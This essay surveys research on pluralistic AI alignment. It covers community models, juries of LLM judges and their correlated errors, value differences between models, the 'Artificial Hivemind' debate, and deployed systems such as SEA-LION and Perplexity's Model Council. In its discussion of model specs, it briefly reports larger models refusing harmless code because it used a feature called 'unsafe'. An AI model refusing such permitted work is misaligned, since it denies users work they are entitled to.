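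Community models seem to do better with human judges than on coverage scores. When two volunteers compared answers to 100 health scenarios, they preferred VISPA to the unassisted model 84% of the time, but to Modular Pluralism only 65% of the time. This suggests indirectly that community models did better than the unassisted model. In the earlier health tests, people also judged community models more favourably against the prompt than GPT-4 did, although the prompt still did best against them of the alternatives tested. The studies were small, and the judges weren't members of the communities concerned.

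Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives the judge may have limited information about. They also suggest a separate list of reasonable views for each group, since using one list for everyone assumes that groups agree about what is reasonable. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two newer benchmarks that start from human opinions. OvertonBench bases its coverage score on human judgments, while PluralEval extracts opinions from real discussions and checks which of them an answer expresses.

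*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) shows that measured coverage depends on what is counted. Gemini 2.5 with persona prompts covered 98% of the aspects of books that human reviewers discussed, but all models covered a considerably smaller share of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of aspects that appear together in a review. Prompting may therefore be good at listing considerations but worse at reproducing how particular people combine them. A good community model ought to be better at reproducing those combinations, but value coverage wouldn't measure that advantage.

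### Why the community models lost

Political models may have been the wrong ones to consult on health questions, which would explain the health results. Replacing them with cultural models raised coverage only slightly, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points on three base models, and using a base model specialised in mental health made the results worse. But none of these studies trained community models on the writing of patients, disabled people or religious groups with distinctive views on medicine, so the explanation is still plausible.

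The 7-billion-parameter community models may also be too weak. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* tested something close to this by replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the far larger DeepSeek-V3 to write its persona comments. Accuracy on groups' survey answers rose for six of the seven base models, and for ChatGPT it rose from 49.9% to 74.0%. Coverage fell for four of the seven. Weak comments could therefore explain much of the steering failure, especially when a capable base model has to follow a bad comment, but they probably don't explain the low coverage.

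The summarising step is a better explanation for that. Before the base model summarised them, the six community comments together covered 47.84% of the relevant values, more than any aligned model covered with the pluralism prompt. The final answers covered about 20% on average. Some of this loss is unavoidable because six comments contain far more text than one answer. Some values were also missing from the comments themselves. In the kidney example, none of the community models mentioned autonomy or religious belief. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* also objects to the extra summarising step.

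However, even a better summary might not justify the community training. Shetty and colleagues gave ordinary Mistral-7B, the model family behind the community models, roles such as patient or community health worker. GPT-4o picked the most relevant roles for each situation from a pool of 60. Before summarising, six role-playing models covered 44.16% of the values and ten covered 49.37%. The community models covered less than four points more than the six role-playing models, and using ten roles closed that gap. The comparison slightly favours the roles because GPT-4o chose them to suit each situation, but it is the most direct evidence that variety matters more than training on a community's text.

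### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment would keep the base model and the length of the final answer fixed, and change only the source of the six comments. They could come from models trained on communities relevant to the topic, from the same small model playing those communities, from the small model with no role, or from the base model playing the communities itself. Readers would see each set of comments both as written and as a summary. The baseline would be the pluralism prompt, with the same length limit.

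If trained models beat the same small model prompted to play a role, community training adds something. If the base model does best when it plays the communities itself, the small models are too weak. A large gap between the comments and their summaries would suggest a problem in the summarising step. Running everything on both political and medical questions would test the choice of communities. For survey questions, the unassisted model with an adjusted temperature should also be a baseline. Members of the communities should judge the answers, because they can say whether their views appear and are fairly worded.

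None of the existing tests of community models uses a current frontier model. The newest base models tested are Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, both small models from 2025. Studies with stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, tested only prompting. A frontier model would probably summarise comments more faithfully, which would help community models. It would also have more information about each community, so a small community model might add less.

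## Whether the models differ enough to represent different values

If every juror ranks the answers in the same order, the voting rule makes no difference. If every assistant in a market leans the same way, some users have nothing suitable to choose. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular), and five models score between 0.7 and 0.9. Any weighted average of their scores also lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so no mix can represent someone at 0.3. Adding a sixth model at 0.8 would not help this person, but adding one at 0.2 would, because a mix could then reach 0.3. The market alignment condition fails in the same way when all providers share a bias.

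Anyone who builds a jury or a market out of existing models needs those models to differ in their values. Much of the evidence people cite on this question is about whether models make the same mistakes rather than whether they share values.

### How many votes a panel is worth

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

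Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people probably fall for the same ones. The pattern of which models shared errors is more informative. Sharing a developer raised the match rate by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

The effective number of votes measures how much a panel loses in this way. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average error of n judges then has variance

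(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judges were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1. More judges hardly help, since a panel of any size with this correlation is worth less than 1/0.4 = 2.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli recorded a 1 if a judge disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators and a 0 if it agreed. The correlation in the formula is the average correlation between these scores across all 36 pairs of judges. It therefore measures shared errors, so two judges don't count as dependent just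 because both are usually right.

The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The equivalent number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar datasets, and 1.99 on a test of picking the better of two chatbot answers. When the judges reasoned step by step, the original 2.18 fell to 1.94. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time.

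Picking judges from different companies made little difference here too. The average correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same items. This comparison favours people because the most common human answer is correct by definition.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim reported a somewhat higher figure in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026). Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

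They also trained one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice with the same method, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of the training run. Adding the second copy raised the effective number of votes by 0.11. That figure alone is weak evidence that the copies are alike, since by the formula an eleventh judge with an average correlation would add only about 0.09 to their main panel. The correlations are better evidence of similarity, since they were 0.36 to 0.39 between the two copies and averaged 0.24 between different models. The community models in *Modular Pluralism* also share a base model, but they learned from different texts, which may separate them more than a new seed does.

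The strongest models were the least independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to an effective number of 1.4 independent votes. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority vote of the three strongest models was still more accurate than that of the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%). Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict accuracy.

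### Shared errors are not shared values

Correlated errors are a reason to suspect that models share values, because similar training texts and similar post-training could produce both, but they don't prove it. Two models can give the same wrong date for a treaty and still disagree about whether the country should have signed it. Models that make unrelated mistakes can also share a moral outlook.

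Kohli's items are closer to matters of opinion than the questions in a history quiz are. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so many of the judges' "errors" were answers that differed from a contested majority view. But the annotators disagreed about what sentences imply, which is less a matter of opinion than abortion is. On the 179 clearer items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the dependence among them.

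It is also unclear what the effective number of votes would mean for values. The formula measures errors from a correct answer, and on a moral question the nearest equivalent is a particular person's answer. If five models fall between 0.7 and 0.9 on the scale from traditional to secular, they all miss on the same side for someone at 0.3, but their misses partly cancel for someone at 0.8. The same panel could therefore count as several votes for one community and little more than one for another. None of these studies calculates the effective number of votes this way, so the figure of about two doesn't apply to pluralism.

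### What 15,000 people preferred

The best evidence about values comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta and elsewhere that also produced the Community Alignment dataset. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a dimension of values. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

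The analysis used two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might prefer an answer that draws on their faith, or a secular one about allowing time to heal. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

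In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle but spread well into every combination of the two dimensions. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell on those dimensions. In English, almost all the models' scores were both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

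Part of the spread among people comes from how it was measured. Only about 14 of the 20 requests each person saw concerned these two dimensions, and an average of so few choices varies a good deal by chance, whereas the models' scores averaged more requests. People also chose from a menu while the models wrote freely, and GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own only 80–91% of the time. But chance would scatter people's scores in all directions, so it doesn't explain why all 21 models differ from the human average in the same direction, which is the more important result for juries and markets.

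However, the models' lean varies by language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The lean can also affect juries trained on people's preferences, because the answers people compare usually come from language models. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time, averaged across models. Someone who never sees a traditional answer can't show a preference for one. Standard training methods had trouble learning these preferences even from PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models. Like a fixed set of reward bases, such data could leave a juror unable to represent what is distinctive about a religious community.

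### Comparing the developers' models directly

Several studies compare models using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, tradition and power. One of them, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), turned 3,000 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that express different values. It then counted how often each of ten models chose each value. The profiles of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00, although five of the models were American and five Chinese. Among 47 Americans who answered some of the same questions, the correlation between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

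This overstates how alike the models are. Suppose two models face 100 choices between honesty and kindness, and each chooses kindness 60 times. Their profiles are identical, but they could have made opposite choices in as many as 80 cases. Each person also answered only about 107 questions, so the human profiles contain much more noise. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. The models all seem to have learned something close to the average person's priorities, roughly as critics of pooled training would expect.

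In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict, such as a request for a story that makes shoplifting look exciting, with no moral lesson. They gave these to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency.

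The study's design favoured this result. The researchers deliberately made many requests more extreme, and they compared the companies' values only on requests that had already produced strong disagreement. They also asked Claude 4 Opus to list what was distinctive about each model's answer. Still, differences in hard cases are the ones that matter for a jury, because it exists to settle such cases.

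The differences between companies are less useful for pluralism than they appear. Many concern whether to refuse a request, as when larger models declined to write harmless code because it used a programming feature called "unsafe". Models from the same company also disagreed. The final dataset has 26,295 requests that split OpenAI's five models and 20,790 that split Anthropic's five, compared with 43,960 that split all twelve. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to gaps and contradictions in the companies' written rules. When a model's response results from a gap in its rules, it adds variety to a panel but doesn't represent the values of anyone in particular.

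Other comparisons find broad similarity. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports similar priorities across 44 models, with a few exceptions. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten leading models from nine providers choose between acts that involve different moral concerns, and acts related to sanctity had the lowest average rating for every model. This shared preference is weak, however. On the usual scale for such ratings, the average gap between the highest and lowest concerns means that a model would choose the higher-rated one in about 57% of direct comparisons.

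Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models in the same ten-dimensional space as 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They conclude that the models cluster tightly at the edge of the human range, but their figures show more variety than that. Doubao 1.5, a Chinese model, was 0.54 from the human average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 from it. The two must therefore be at least 0.97 apart, compared with the paper's human benchmark of 0.53. Small open models were scattered more widely, and the effect of post-training on a model's position depended on the developer. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a more varied pool of models, although a model that is far from the others isn't necessarily close to any real community.

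The studies also differ on which values the models share. Benevolence was among the highest values in the questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used and in *Value Portrait*, but among the lowest in *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models as agents using software tools to carry out tasks. Stimulation, meaning novelty and excitement, came first for nine of the twelve closed models in the World Values comparison. The models had similar results within each test, but some of that similarity may come from reacting to the test in the same way.

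A single model's answers can also change with the format of the question. In an example from *STONIC* (2026), GLM-4.7 rated one answer highest, chose a different one after the order of the options changed, and then wrote about safety and control when it answered freely. The relevant test for a jury of models is therefore how they vote on the questions the jury will face, in the format it will use.

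### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that models are alike is about what they write. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They measured the similarity of the answers with an embedding model, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps.

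In the main example, most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using the original researchers' data. They agree that the river dominates, as it appeared in 90.2% of the original answers they re-examined and in 80.5% of new answers from 15 other models. But weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, and the rest formed many small groups. This matters because a better prompt might bring out rarer ideas that already appear by default.

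Their more important objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are around 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in the original study, even though it used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same question therefore explains much of the apparent sameness, but not all of it.

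There is still no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might make the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* already concedes part of the criticism, describing the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale, and the river and weaver groups as regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot.

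Neither side's results bear directly on values. An answer that supports car-free streets and one that opposes them can share most of their vocabulary and get a high similarity score. Two answers with the same values can use quite different images.

### Variety from prompts instead of more models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make the answers more varied. The most effective prompt told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised one measure of variety, roughly the number of independent ways the embeddings differ, from 44 to 120. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The prompt seems to have changed the wording and made the most common idea less dominant without adding many new ones.

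Prompts that ask for different values did better. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Answers from one model prompted this way also worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models for training models to follow different preferences. They conclude that models have learned about other values but don't express them by default. Dong and colleagues also found that written instructions attached to an agent, known as skills, shifted its values more decisively than changing the software that runs it.

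This weakens the case for a jury of different companies' chatbots. Twenty-one brands of chatbot on their default settings offer less variety of values than one model given a suitable instruction. Small open models with unusual training could add variety, as could reward models that learn from people who have seen a wide enough range of answers.

This is less of a problem for markets, because a new provider doesn't have to copy the current providers' defaults. If most people are less secular or less self-expressive than every leading model, a company or community has an obvious opportunity to offer a model closer to their values. Users could also ask an existing assistant for a traditional answer, but they would have to know to ask, and they would get that model's idea of a traditional answer.

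## What has been built and used outside research

CuMA, MOSAIC, Freedman's jury and Modular Pluralism still appear to be research prototypes, although the code for Modular Pluralism is public. Products with a similar structure have reached users, but most serve purposes other than pluralism.

| Design | What has reached users | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Community models | Small chatbots that follow rules written by a community | Community values |
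| Adapters | Thousands of downloadable adapters on model hubs | Efficiency and artistic style |
| Jury | Perplexity's Model Council, which merges answers instead of voting | Reliability |
| Market | Competing assistants, including regional models | General use and local languages |

### Chatbots with a community's rules

*Community Models*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, describes the closest thing to a deployed pool of community models. Each community writes a set of principles, called a constitution, for an existing model to follow. The organisation doesn't fine-tune a separate model for each community.

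Members propose principles and vote on each other's proposals through pol.is, an online polling tool. The system finds groups of people who voted alike and keeps only the principles that have high support in every group. Suppose a community has one opinion group of 70 people and another of 30. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support a principle, its overall support is 72.5%, so a majority vote would adopt it, but this method rejects it. The method protects minorities within a community, but the constitution will contain little on the issues that divide members.

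When someone asks a question, the model compares it with the constitution, writes a draft, checks the draft against the constitution and revises it. This design does well on the test for a separable part because anyone can read the constitution, the community can replace it without retraining anything, and the code is open source. However, someone outside the community owns the underlying model.

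The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists 22 of these chatbots. Some are experiments, such as one based on quotations from the film director Werner Herzog. AI for Faith combines the world's major religions, so it may not suit a congregation that disagrees with the other religions. Others come from communities with specific needs. Journalists in Sri Lanka wanted help explaining technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Nigerian influencers wanted a chatbot that would recommend local solutions before outside ones. People returning from long prison sentences wanted somewhere to ask questions safely, because therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear.

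All three groups finished their constitutions, but many of the people involved hardly used the resulting chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project explains that most people use AI alone and can prompt an ordinary chatbot for what they need. The comparisons between community models and simple prompting also suggest that prompting can be enough. The organisation now thinks communities should write rules for systems that individuals can't control, such as a school district's AI tutors or a court's legal tools.

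That seems like the right lesson, although the evidence comes from a few small groups. The organisation also admits it had no good plan for getting the chatbots to people, so low use doesn't prove low demand. Moving to institutions would make the task harder. A school district can't leave out every principle that divides parents, because its tutors will still have to answer questions about those subjects.

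### What people change when they copy a model

Model hubs such as Hugging Face let anyone publish an altered copy of an open model, so a community could easily share its own version there. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on the site and traces which ones descend from which. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has a family of 147 models over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct descendants are quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The other five are fine-tuned versions, and only two have descendants of their own. Elsewhere on the site, some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

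*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads from the same site. Google, Meta and OpenAI once accounted for 40–60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was small, and developers outside the top 20 had more than half, even when the researchers credited each download to the developer of the original base model. The site therefore depends less on a handful of base models than it used to, but concentration has started to rise again. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of recent downloads.

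Groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues say such intermediaries make models more efficient and adapt them for artistic expression. For instance, many early adapters made the image generator Stable Diffusion produce images in a particular style. Longpre and colleagues don't list values among the reasons for adapting models.

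However, neither study was designed to look for values. Laufer and colleagues used developers' labels to track changes in models' licence, language and task. A Catholic and a Hindu version of the same chatbot could both be labelled as English text generators with the same licence, so the study can't show how many people adapt models to express different values.

The changes it did track show little sign of growing cultural variety. Base models often list many languages, while their descendants tend to list one or a few, usually including English. Among models that list any language, over 75% list English and 4.4% list Chinese. The labels of models with the same parent are also more alike than those of a parent and its child, which suggests that developers tend to make the same kinds of changes.

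A community looking for a suitable model would also have trouble judging the models it found. A derivative's description is about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of these descriptions include a phrase such as "automatically generated". Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, which makes it harder for a community to find out whose outlook a model might reflect.

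### Regional models built on someone else's

Governments and companies have gone further than most communities by building assistants for a whole region. AI Singapore, a national programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, and has changed the base model several times. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* covers version 3, which AI Singapore built on Google's Gemma 2. Version 4 followed in late 2025, built on Gemma 3 with training support from Google, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*.

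AI Singapore then released another version 4, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents this as a move away from Meta, although SEA-LION had already used Google's models by then. Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, and the regional version was trained on another 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages, about 0.3% as many. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Computer Weekly that the collaboration would help provide AI that is "open, affordable and locally relevant".

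The May 2026 version depends on Alibaba even more. According to AI Singapore's documentation, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the developers started with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and used distillation, training it to reproduce the token probabilities of a larger Qwen model. AI Singapore chose the training examples, but the answers the smaller model learned may well reflect Alibaba's choices about values.

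AI Singapore decides what to train on and publishes the weights under a permissive licence, so Alibaba can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. It has also shown that it can change suppliers. But it still needs another developer to keep releasing good base models on acceptable terms.

The documentation lists tests of skills such as translation, reasoning, following instructions and cultural knowledge, but none measures whether the model's answers match local values. One test counts how often a judge prefers SEA-LION's replies to another model's, but preferences are a poor guide to values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined people's explanations for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's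 values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

Yao and colleagues also compared models, including SEA-LION v4.5, with 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Both general and regional models came closer to the people in a culture when asked to answer as a member of it, but they were still much further from the full sample than a random subset of it was. They were also closer to what people thought their community believed than to what those people believed themselves. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians, which suggests that a national model can still represent larger groups better than smaller ones.

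It is hard to tell how many people use these systems. Google DeepMind reports more than 14,000 downloads for the Gemma 2 project and says that 38 million monthly users of the payment app GoPay have access to an assistant called Dira. Many of those users may never have used Dira, and those who have may not have chosen it for its values.

### Indian models and Indian opinion

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tests regional training more directly by comparing six models built for Indian users with six general ones. Four of the Indian models could be checked against their own base models. Two were based on Llama 2, one on Gemma, and one, Sarvam-M from the Indian company Sarvam AI, on a Mistral model.

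The researchers chose 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, then measured which public each model's answers resembled more. With the questions in English, three Indian models leaned significantly towards the United States and none towards India. Sarvam-M's lean was 22% of the largest possible, more than its base model's. In the survey, 53% of Indian respondents said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which may be the wiser answer but was chosen by 17% of Indians, compared with 63% of Americans.

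The other three Indian models showed no clear lean, while all the general models in this test leaned towards the United States. That could be a small success for regional training, but a model that answered at random could also come out neutral. At least one of the three, Gajendra, was not very capable. It answered 45% of multiple-choice questions about Indian culture correctly, compared with 57% for its Llama base model.

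The problem also appeared in ordinary use. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o and some without AI. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western or more exotic.

These results are fairly strong evidence that training a model on a region's languages doesn't give it the region's values. They are weaker evidence that no regional model could have those values, because the Indian models were small and their developers weren't trying to match survey answers. Survey answers are also an imperfect target. Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to a values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could match a country's survey results and still give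 people there advice they wouldn't endorse.

### Perplexity's Model Council

The best-known product that resembles a jury is Model Council, which the AI search company Perplexity launched in February 2026. Three models answer the same question, and another model merges their answers. The product has little to do with values. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* presents it as a way to help people decide which AI to trust, since different models are better at different tasks. According to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*, Perplexity regards accuracy as its main strength. At launch, Model Council was available only on the web, to subscribers on the company's Max plan.

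The idea is that users can be more confident when the models agree and more careful when they don't. This is sensible up to a point, but leading models often make the same mistakes. Agreement is even less informative on moral questions, because three assistants with the same secular lean will agree without representing religious people.

Still, Model Council shows that a company can sell a product that runs several models for each question. Users can also open each model's full answer instead of relying on the merged version. A pluralistic council could use the same interface with models that have different values, but its instructions for merging answers would have to change. For Overton pluralism, they should call for keeping reasonable disagreements rather than trying to resolve them for the sake of accuracy.

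### What six extra models cost

*Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that consulting community models takes more compute than prompting, but argues that several models with 7 billion parameters add little compute when the base model has hundreds of billions. Whether this is true depends on how many of its parameters the base model uses for each token.

Six community models with 7 billion parameters each have 42 billion active parameters in total. If each generates as many tokens as the base model, together they add 60% to the computation of a dense 70-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token. They add only about 4% to that of a dense model with a trillion parameters. But many of the largest models now use a small part of their weights for each token. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones.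 The six community models would more than double its computation per token.

The base model also has to process the comments, which usually takes more computation than generating them. Suppose a question is 50 tokens long, each comment 150 and the final answer 300. Without comments, the base model processes 350 tokens. With six comments, it processes 1,250, and each community model processes another 200. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of active parameters, which gives the following totals.

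| Base model | Active parameters | Added per generated token | Computation for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion | 70 billion | 60% | 3.9 times the base model alone |
| Dense, 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 4% | 3.6 times |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 131% | 4.3 times |

More than three-quarters of the extra computation in each case comes from the base model reading the comments. Smaller community models, which *Modular Pluralism* suggests for the future, would therefore save less than shorter comments would. The difference in price would probably be smaller than the difference in computation, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. An operator could also consult the community models only when a question involves contested values.

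A community that wants to run a whole assistant the size of AI Singapore's 27-billion-parameter model would need to rent or buy professional hardware, or rely on someone else's. AI Singapore says the model needs about 51 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than a home computer's graphics card normally has.

### Hateful communities and common limits

A system that lets communities express their values can also help a hateful community express its own. The central control that weakens a community's contribution is useful here, because an operator who runs the whole system can refuse to connect the hateful community's model or disconnect it later, and the base model can leave out that model's comments.

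Open models have no such operator. Someone can download one, train it on hateful material and run it in private. The original developer can set conditions in the licence, but these often disappear as people copy the model. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across about 320,000 links between parent models and their descendants, and found that the licence had changed in about 15% of cases, usually to a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on the model to include the licence. When developers of Gemma derivatives changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which limits what people may use the model for. The new licence may not be legally valid, but people who download the derivative may never see the original terms.

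Some developers leave safety training to the people who use their models. AI Singapore, for example, warns that its model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do this training themselves. A bank and a small volunteer group could therefore release assistants based on the same model with very different safety limits.

Letting communities write their own rules doesn't solve the problem either. The Collective Intelligence Project's voting method protects minorities inside the community but gives outsiders no vote. If every opinion group in a community despises the same outsiders, a hateful principle will pass easily.

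Some common limits therefore have to come from outside the community. Limits on actions, such as helping someone threaten or harass a person, are easier to set because they can apply to every community without judging its beliefs. It is harder to set limits on beliefs, since a strict religious group may regard its teaching about women as ordinary doctrine while others regard it as hateful. A rule that excluded every view someone finds hateful would leave little for a pluralistic system to represent.

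Operators also have their own interests. The former prisoners' constitution requires the chatbot to always put a lawyer's advice ahead of contact with a parole officer. The Collective Intelligence Project believes outside experts probably wouldn't have thought of this rule. A parole department that ran the system might well call the rule unsafe and remove it. Operators should therefore publish their limits and explain why they reject a community's rule, and the community should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the operator.
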